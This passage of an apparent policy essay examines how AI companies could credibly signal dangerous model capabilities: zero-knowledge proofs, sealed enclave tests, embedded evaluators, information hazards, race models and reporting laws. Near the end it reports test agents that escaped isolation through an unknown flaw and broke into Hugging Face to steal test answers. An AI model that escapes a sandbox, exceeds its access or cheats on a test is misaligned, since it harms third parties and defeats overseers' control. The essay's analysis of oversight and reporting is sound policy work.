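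Google had discussed the disclosure with the US government. It wanted cryptocurrency developers to start moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, which takes years, and it worried that they would wait if they thought the danger was remote. But publishing the circuits could help an attacker. An unsupported claim was also risky, because a false alarm could damage the public confidence that a currency depends on.

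### What Google proved

The proof covers a narrower claim than the announcement. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), it shows that Google has a circuit, identified by its hash, with at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million total operations. The circuit correctly adds points on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, for all 9,024 test inputs. A second proof covers a circuit with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

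Adding points takes more computation than any other step of the attack, which performs it 28 times. Including table lookups, the whole attack would need about 81 million gates with the first circuit, within the 90 million that Google announced.

Google could not test every possible input, but the circuit does not have to be perfect. If it gets 1 percent of inputs wrong, the attack fails at most 1 percent of the time. The 9,024 tests were meant to rule out a higher error rate. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would pass every test with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁹.

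This calculation assumes that Google did not pick only inputs its circuit could handle. Google therefore had the test program derive the inputs from the circuit, so any change to the circuit produced a new set. To cheat, Google would have had to keep altering a faulty circuit until it happened to handle all 9,024 of its inputs correctly, which would take far more attempts than any computer could make.

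Google then ran the test program inside software that produces a zero-knowledge proof of whatever it runs. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit. Google revealed some general facts about its method, but they were standard in recent research. The proof does not cover the estimates of physical qubits or running time, which depend on assumptions about future hardware. Google set out those assumptions in the paper for readers to judge.

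### A forged proof and an open copy

On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a proof that appeared to beat Google's, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification software accepted the proof, but no quantum computer could have run the circuit. The firm had found mistakes in Google's test program that let a rigged input pass the tests with a false count of the resources it used. A real forger could have used the same mistakes to claim any number of gates, including a plausible one.

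Google corrected the program, and the mistakes did not affect its own results. Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof changes what a reader has to trust. A reader no longer has to trust Google's physicists about the size of the circuit, but does have to trust the test program, the proof software and the people who wrote them. The firm could find the mistakes because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. An AI company should do the same, and give outsiders time to attack the program before asking people to rely on such a proof.

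On 1 June the French researcher André Schrottenloher published a complete design and its code. The design, described in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), needs nearly the same resources as Google's, with slightly more qubits and fewer gates. The table gives the resources needed for one point addition. Its last three rows come from ECDSA.Fail, an open contest on the same problem.

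| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| Contest, July circuit adapted for a real attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |
| Contest, leading entry on 12 November | 1,227 | 0.7 million |

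*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which more than 100 people, working with AI agents, published circuit improvements that others could build on. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of gates, and by late July the best score was less than half of Google's. This comparison overstates the improvement because the contest task was slightly easier than the one an attacker would face, but the circuit adapted to the attacker's task still needed fewer qubits and gates than either of Google's. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) records the November entry. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest paper.

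Google had published the key technique before it tried to keep the circuits secret. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the more efficient method, describes what happened in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). Four months before the announcement, his team had explained how to multiply numbers in less space in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points on an elliptic curve. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and realized the technique would work there too. Gidney writes that the team knew this could happen and did not expect the secret to last the year.

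Gidney had been happy to try a zero-knowledge proof, but now thinks Google should publish such results openly. He gives three reasons:

- Announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred.
- People solve a problem more easily when they know a solution exists.
- The proof identifies who has the secret, so criminals or spies know whom to threaten.

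The first two reasons apply to any credible first-stage signal, whether or not it uses cryptography. The third depends on how valuable the secret is, and Gidney was thinking of a world in which quantum computers could already run the attack.

Google's proof gave readers good reason to believe the warning two months before they could inspect a circuit. But two months of secrecy gave little extra time to defenders who need years, and Google's own deadline for changing its cryptography is 2029. An AI company might be able to keep its details secret for longer, since a rival that knows a model's score still has to train a comparable model. The company would have to check whether its earlier publications had already revealed the important parts, which Google did not do in time.

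### Sealed tests of hidden models

In principle, an AI company could prove that the model with a certain hash scored at least 60 percent on the questions with another hash, without making the model or the questions public. But proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the result of a 322-question test, like the virology test SecureBio used, would take about 80 hours even if the model needed only one run for each answer. Leading models are much larger and often write thousands of words before they answer.

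Sealed hardware is faster. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to see into. An AI security institute could use one to test a company's model as follows:

1. The company and the institute agree on a test program, and both read its code.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash.
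3. Both sides check the hash. The company then sends its model in encrypted form, and the institute sends its questions.
4. The program runs the test, releases only the score and deletes everything else.

The company cannot train a later model on the questions because it never sees them, and nobody can steal the model from the institute because the institute never has a copy. This arrangement might suit tests of a model's nuclear knowledge, where the government holds the secret questions and the company holds the secret model, although officials might refuse to put classified questions on a company's machine.

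They would have some reason to refuse. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security firm showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and an AI company has that access in its own data centre. A guarded neutral site would be safer for both sides.

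Charnock and colleagues think secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could let evaluators examine models more deeply without exposing company secrets. But they also think the tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all the parties to be online at the same time.

Even a perfect sealed test certifies only a score. OpenAI's o1 and o3 scored the same on the easier version of a virology test, but o3 scored higher on the harder version. A sealed run of the easier test could have certified the equal scores without revealing o3's lead. Someone still has to judge whether the questions measure what a weapon-maker needs to know, and how high a score is dangerous.

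A certified score is also better evidence of danger than of safety, because a low score can be validly certified even when it results from weak elicitation. Sealing the test makes weak elicitation harder to notice, because nobody can read the transcripts and see that the model refused half the questions or that its tools kept crashing. The agreed program could check for some of these problems, but only the ones its writers anticipated.

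The certificate applies to one exact model file. If the company trains the model further, the hash changes and the certificate doesn't cover the new version. So a health ministry would also need to know that customers were using the tested version.

The volunteer trial in the invented case could not run on a chip, because specialists had to judge the plans. The company could hash the grades and prove that it had added them up correctly, but somebody would still have to look at the evidence to answer the important questions, which are whether the specialists were competent and whether the two groups were comparable.

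### Embedded evaluators

The person examining the evidence should be someone the public trusts and the company is willing to give access to. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

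Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk staff. It encouraged its employees to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe these redactions and comment on whether they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

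OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
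| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto for the company | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's terms are stronger as written. An evaluator with a fixed scope may never see the evidence that matters, and "confidential information" could cover nearly everything a company knows. A delay could also make a warning useless if the model went on sale in the meantime. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different skills, which makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same problem or be friends with the company's managers.

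In early November, METR published its first assessment after Anthropic's announcement, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier.

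METR was at least able to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted information, and which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. By comparison, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions except where noted. A single sentence of this kind lets readers know how much of the argument they can check, and a company should have no safety reason to remove it.

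Inspection can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents. It had found them by using AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts for cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts, and it found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

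Six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, so they depend on searches and on what employees tell them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

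The criticism is strongest against Anthropic's comparison of METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. A bank examiner works for a government that can impose penalties, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR can only publish, but that is the power that matters most for making a warning believable. If Anthropic ended the arrangement just before a bad report, many people would notice and suspect the reason. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because they could soften METR's judgment without anyone intending it. A government institute could also take part, or Anthropic could rotate evaluators every few years.

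An evaluator needs the right knowledge as well as access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's experience with AI research does not qualify it to grade a plan for growing a virus. Anthropic also works with SecureBio for that.

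Of these checks, only an inspector can judge whether a test measures danger, but an inspector is also the easiest to mislead, since the company chooses many of the files and can leave some out. Hash commitments could help. If the company hashed each test record on the day it was made and sent the hash to the inspector, it could not later rewrite or drop a record undetected. It could still avoid hashing a damaging record, so the inspector would also need to speak privately to the staff who ran the tests.

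In the invented case, an AI security institute with this kind of access could add its own statement to the company's first-stage signal:

> The company sent us the hash of its decision rule on 10 January, before the trial began. We have since read the rule, all 80 plans and the graders' notes, and interviewed four of the staff who ran the trial. Two of our specialists regraded the plans. We agree that the model has crossed the company's biology threshold. The company redacted nothing that affects this conclusion.

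## When the signal itself does the harm

A statement like the institute's gives attackers and rival companies, as well as a health ministry, good reason to believe that a model is dangerous. The fifth premise, that the signal does no harm of its own, could be false because people find it easier to do something once they know it is possible, because a warning draws attackers to a weapon they had overlooked, or because a rival cuts corners to catch up.

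### Knowing that something is possible

Gidney argued that people solve a problem more easily if they know it has a solution. He mentioned George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Software security is a better test of this claim.

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as google.com into the numerical address of a computer. An attacker could use the flaw to send people who typed a bank's name to a fake site. Kaminsky worked in secret with software makers, who released fixes together on 8 July. He told the public that the flaw was serious, promised the details at a conference 30 days later, and asked other researchers not to speculate before then. Edge (2008) reported that they largely ignored the request. The details came out after 13 days, according to CircleID's *Day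 30*.

Halvar Flake, a reverse-engineering expert, read a basic text on DNS in his spare time and posted a guess about the flaw on 21 July. He warned readers that he had done "pretty much no protocol work". Matasano, a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed, then posted a confirmation and quickly deleted it, but copies survived. Accounts differ on how much Flake had worked out. techpartner.news' *Major DNS flaw revealed* called his guess "right on", whereas natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, thought it was incomplete and that Matasano had supplied the rest. If natron was right, Matasano did part of the damage after Kaminsky had trusted it with the details.

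The fixes also gave researchers a clue. A DNS server accepts a reply only if it carries the right transaction number, and with only 65,536 possible numbers, a forger could hope to guess it. The fix made servers vary a second number too, which raised the number of combinations to about a billion. Anyone who studied the fix could tell that the flaw involved forged replies. Still, people had used DNS since the 1980s without publishing this attack, so the announcement almost certainly sped up its rediscovery. After the early leak about PHP2Shell, sample attacks appeared within hours. Metzger (2008) was not surprised that the secret got out, but was glad of the extra two weeks to install fixes.

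The atomic bomb is the larger precedent. In *Loose Talk*, a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) writes that once the US had destroyed Hiroshima "the biggest secret was out", because everyone knew that a bomb would work. But Stalin's government had good evidence of this four years earlier. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian of the Soviet bomb explains that a spy passed Moscow a British report in 1941 concluding that a bomb was feasible within a few years. Nobody acted on it, because the army was trying to keep the Germans out of Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

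The Soviet Union began a small atomic bomb project during the war, and in May 1945 its leaders asked for another 400 people for the main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme, which involved more than 600,000 people by 1951. News of the bombing seems to have changed Soviet priorities more than Soviet knowledge. A confirmed result from one AI company could likewise persuade a rival's directors to fund work that their own scientists already believed possible.

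Even with Stalin's full support, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the American one. Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that a shortage of uranium and weak industry slowed the programme most. The Americans and their partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Gordin adds that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years. Since scientists in every later programme knew from the start that a bomb was possible, not knowing this can't have been the main obstacle. The Soviet case doesn't show the effect of the signal alone, because Moscow also had spies inside the project, and days after Hiroshima the US government published a technical history that Soviet scientists read closely.

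The physicist Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's nuclear project, heard about Hiroshima while the British were holding him in a country house. He told a colleague that evening that a bomb would need tons of uranium. Eight days later he gave a lecture with a far smaller and more accurate figure. Meyer and Schwarz (2015) argue in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* that his report of 1939–40 already contained what he needed, although it looks as though the news helped him solve a problem he had got wrong for years. They think he mentioned tons because he was using a simplified model to explain the bomb to a chemist. On their account, he could have worked out the answer earlier but had no reason to.

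### Drawing an attacker's attention

People who worry about attention hazards often cite a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, sent to its military chief on 15 April 1999. A journalist found it on a computer he bought in Kabul. In the translation printed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri writes that al-Qaeda "only became aware of" chemical and biological weapons "when the enemy drew our attention to them". He says the enemy did this by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them "simply with easily available materials".

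The original wording therefore supports the usual summary, but adds that Zawahiri had noticed his enemies saying the weapons were easy to make as well as dangerous. A company says much the same thing when it announces that its model can help a novice make a known weapon.

The message is weaker evidence about why al-Qaeda started its programme. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced the group's interest to the nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Another possible source is William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar reportedly turned up in Afghanistan, but nobody has shown that Zawahiri had him in mind. Osama bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, so the group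 wanted such weapons before Zawahiri wrote the message.

The attention led al-Qaeda to start a weapons programme, but the programme did not produce a weapon. The group set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 to start it. The first scientist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the US-led invasion in 2001.

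The same kind of warning could do more harm today if attackers could use a model past a biology threshold. Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist was the fastest way to get a weapon, but the group never found a good one. Such a model might partly replace that specialist.

One message cannot show how often warnings have this effect. Groups rarely leave a record when they hear a warning and do nothing, or when they give up because the warning led someone to improve security.

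### Telling rivals where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that information makes a race more dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its chance of avoiding a disaster equals its safety level.

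Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such enemies have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. If both teams know both numbers, the leader knows the other team can score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own number, the best strategy is a safety level of half its capability. The leader then wins with a safety level of 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

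If the weaker team's capability is 0.4 instead, a leader who knows this can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls to zero. A leader who doesn't know it still runs a 25 percent risk. Knowledge makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer, so the overall effect depends on which is more likely. The table gives the average risk for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

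| | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the second row, knowing the rival's capability reduces the risk. In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't even know their own capability, but a company that tests its models can hardly avoid knowing.

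Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance nearly guarantees victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, and a 99 percent chance at 50. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing a rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when decisiveness is above about 6 (at 6, the same lead gives a 65 percent chance). Below that level, luck matters more, and teams gain too little from cutting corners.

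Cases from the Cold War illustrate the model, though they don't test it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public in 1957, and the US, which had been in no hurry, put up its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. But secrecy also led to one of the worst races. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force, which could not check, expected hundreds. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four and the US had 40, and by 1965 the US had more than 1,000. The missile race suggests that a vague signal with no evidence behind it can alarm a rival more than the truth would.

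Both models treat safety as a single choice, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow AI capabilities development so safety work could catch up, and several rivals voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, each firm slows down as long as the other does, and both race if either cheats. The longer a firm can hide a new model before deploying it, the more time it has to build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

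The delay matters only when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low, the firms race no matter how well they can see each other, and if it is high enough, they can sustain a slowdown despite any delay. In the middle range, a prompt first-stage signal could reduce racing. But seeing a rival may not be enough, because according to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that doubt their rivals' rationality may end up racing regardless.

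*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence, from people playing a simplified AI race. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which helped them catch up in the game. This counts against the hope that a company will relax once it learns it is losing, although volunteers in a game have much less at stake than a company's directors.

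Among AI companies, the harm a signal does depends largely on how decisive a lead in the race would be. Several companies sell leading models at the same time, so small leads do not seem to have decided much yet. Automated AI research could change this, because a company whose models speed up its own research might pull away from the rest. A signal about the threshold for automated AI research is therefore the most likely to start a dangerous race.

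### What an AI signal leaves out

Flake needed only a textbook to guess the DNS flaw, and an outside researcher matched Google's secret quantum circuits in two months by reading earlier papers. But a company that hears of a rival's dangerous model learns what the model can do, not how to build it. It still needs chips, data and months of training, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium. If the model is on sale, however, an attacker doesn't have to build anything and can learn from a warning which model to try.

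Companies already publish test scores, and often a danger rating, when they launch a model, so a first-stage signal adds little to what attackers know about a public model. It adds much more about an unreleased model. Attackers cannot use that model unless they steal it, but rivals learn something they could not have found on a leaderboard. A signal before launch therefore carries less risk of misuse and more risk of racing than one at launch.

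Silence would not hide the ability for long anyway, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, a research group, October 2026) estimates how far they trail the best closed models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) uses general benchmark scores and puts the gap at about three months. Neither figure measures help with biological weapons, where the gap could differ.

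Suppose a company discovers a dangerous ability two months before it releases a model. If the gap runs from release, an open-weight model might match the ability about five months after the discovery by Raschka's estimate, or eight to nine months by Epoch AI's. Defenders can use those months only if somebody tells them about the ability. This is the best argument for sending a signal despite the risks. The company should still keep a workable plan for a pathogen secret, but this will help less once a free model can write a similar plan.

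### Matching the signal to the audience

The risk depends on the subject of the signal, how specific it is and who receives it. The evidence supports only a rough ranking.

| Domain | Main danger | Least risky signal | Most risky signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attackers search where the signal points | A public notice that a model is good at finding flaws | A public notice that names an unfixed product |
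| Biological and chemical weapons | New attackers take an interest | A private notice to an AI security institute before release | A public notice that a model on sale makes a named weapon easy |
| Automated AI research | Rivals speed up | A private notice to a government institute | A notice to close rivals who have no agreement to slow down |

A general cyber warning is the safest to publish. Criminals already know AI can help them, and the thousands of people who maintain software can't all join a trusted group. A public biology warning is riskier, and it is less necessary because a few health agencies, DNA suppliers and institutes can do most of the early work.

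Narrowing the audience reduces all three dangers, which is one reason to send early warnings to AI security institutes, as Pistillo and Stix propose. An institute could then ask every developer to run the same biology test without saying that one of them had crossed the threshold. But Matasano's mistake shows that even a well-meaning recipient can let a secret out. The company would also have to make sure that an omission from its usual public reports didn't reveal the result.

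Describing the domain less specifically helps mainly against attackers, and only up to a point. A company that says only that its model crossed "one of our thresholds" hides little more than one that says "biology", because most companies have only a few thresholds and an attacker could try each subject in turn. The vaguer wording would also leave a hospital unsure whether the warning concerned it.

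Vaguer wording does almost nothing to reduce competition, because rivals learn that the company is ahead whichever domain it names. To avoid setting off a race, the company would have to keep the signal from its rivals or get them to report their own results on the same dates.

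## What companies must report and what governments can do with it

Companies are more likely to report on the same dates if a law makes them. The EU and three American states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. But none of these laws requires a company to tell anyone promptly that a model in testing has crossed a danger threshold. Some companies have made promises about this, but most of the promises are vague.

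### Reporting duties in December 2026

The table sorts the duties and promises by what triggers them. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Trigger | Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or general ability | EU AI Act, Article 52 | The developer tells the European Commission | 2 weeks |
| Release | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report | By release |
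| Release | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | A large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments | By release |
| Calendar | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | A large developer sends a state office a summary of risks from internal use | Every 3 months, or on another schedule |
| Incident | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer tells the authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
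| Incident | California SB 53 | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| Incident | New York RAISE Act | The developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Incident | Illinois SB 315 | The developer tells the state's emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| Test result | Anthropic's promise (as of 2025) | Anthropic tells a US government body | None stated |
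| Test result | Google DeepMind's promise (as of 2025) | Google DeepMind "aims" to tell governments | None stated |

The EU's two-week notice mostly reports how big a model is, which limits its use as a first-stage signal. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must send it when a model meets a threshold for computing power or "high-impact capabilities", or when the developer learns that it will. High-impact capabilities are those that match the most advanced models, so this test measures general ability rather than danger. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that the rule matters most for the computing-power threshold, because companies allocate computing power before training begins. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the developer must show that the model meets the condition and may argue against the classification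 in the same notice. The Commission therefore learns early that a powerful model is coming, but not whether it can help someone make a pathogen.

The EU gets more detail from companies that sign the Code of Practice, which they can do to show that they comply with the Act. By the time they put a new model on the EU market, these companies must give the AI Office a report on the risks they found and how they reduced them. A company that finds a danger months before launch may not have to report it until then. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

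California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main reporting duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The listed causes include giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of such risks, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

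Every three months, a California developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. This duty can cover unreleased models, but it mainly suits dangers such as a model evading the company's control. The trial in the invented case was about what customers could do with the model, so the company could reasonably argue that the duty did not apply. The developer can also choose another reasonable schedule by giving the state written notice. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter on this point, because the state office must agree to the schedule.

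Under these laws, the company in the invented case could therefore probably keep its result from every government until it released the model. It could not publicly claim in the meantime that the model was harmless, because California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

An order by President Biden briefly required developers of the largest AI models to give the US government the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two of the proposals now in Congress would give the government other ways to learn of such results. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the MONITOR Act would require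 approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Redaction and confidentiality

California and New York let companies remove material from published reports to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of removing it, and must keep the full version for five years. These requirements resemble the public log of withheld material that Navaie proposed, but they don't set a date for reconsidering the decision to withhold.

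In both states, incident reports and reports about the risks of internal use are exempt from public records laws. California also limits access to the internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know". But California's exemption covers only the kinds of report it lists, so it might not cover a result about misuse by customers that a company volunteered. The company would then have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for trade secrets, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to send the result.

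The states differ on who else may see the reports. New York's office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly allows this for incident reports but does not mention the summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises such limits because a state agency that learns of a national security risk may lack both the expertise and the authority to deal with it.

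The penalties are small for companies of this size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois may get better compliance through independent audits of frontier models, which it is the first state to require, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reported that the auditors would check every year whether companies had kept their own safety commitments.

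### What the companies have promised

Those commitments include little about notifying governments. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded a promise by Anthropic to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's baseline protections. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but even under the old wording the notice had lost much of its value, because Anthropic had been applying stronger protections to its leading models since May 2025. Google DeepMind's aim to notify governments covers only unmitigated risks, so the company need not tell anyone about a risk it believes its safeguards address.

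The institute found no promise by OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify governments. A company can still disclose without one, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said in its survey response to the institute that it had set up a 24-hour protocol and contacts for reaching government agencies about particular risks, such as biology. The institute recorded nothing as specific from the American companies, though Z.ai's account is self-reported.

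*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The lowest marks went to basic parts of risk management. For example, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development.

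The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. The standard is also strict for a young industry. But for someone waiting for a warning, the wording matters most, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "consider" something.

Companies also share information with each other under a voluntary agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models, threats against them and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participants may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing evaluations.

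That limit only partly addresses the worry about racing, because a company's directors will still know that their company is behind. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it does not say how many warnings the companies exchanged or how many of them concerned capabilities. It is still exploring how to share information with governments.

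### The July 2026 incident

An incident in July 2026 showed how little the state laws require a company to report. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the usual cyber safeguards and isolated the agents from the internet. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

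Arnold and Llerena examined whether state law required OpenAI to report this. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

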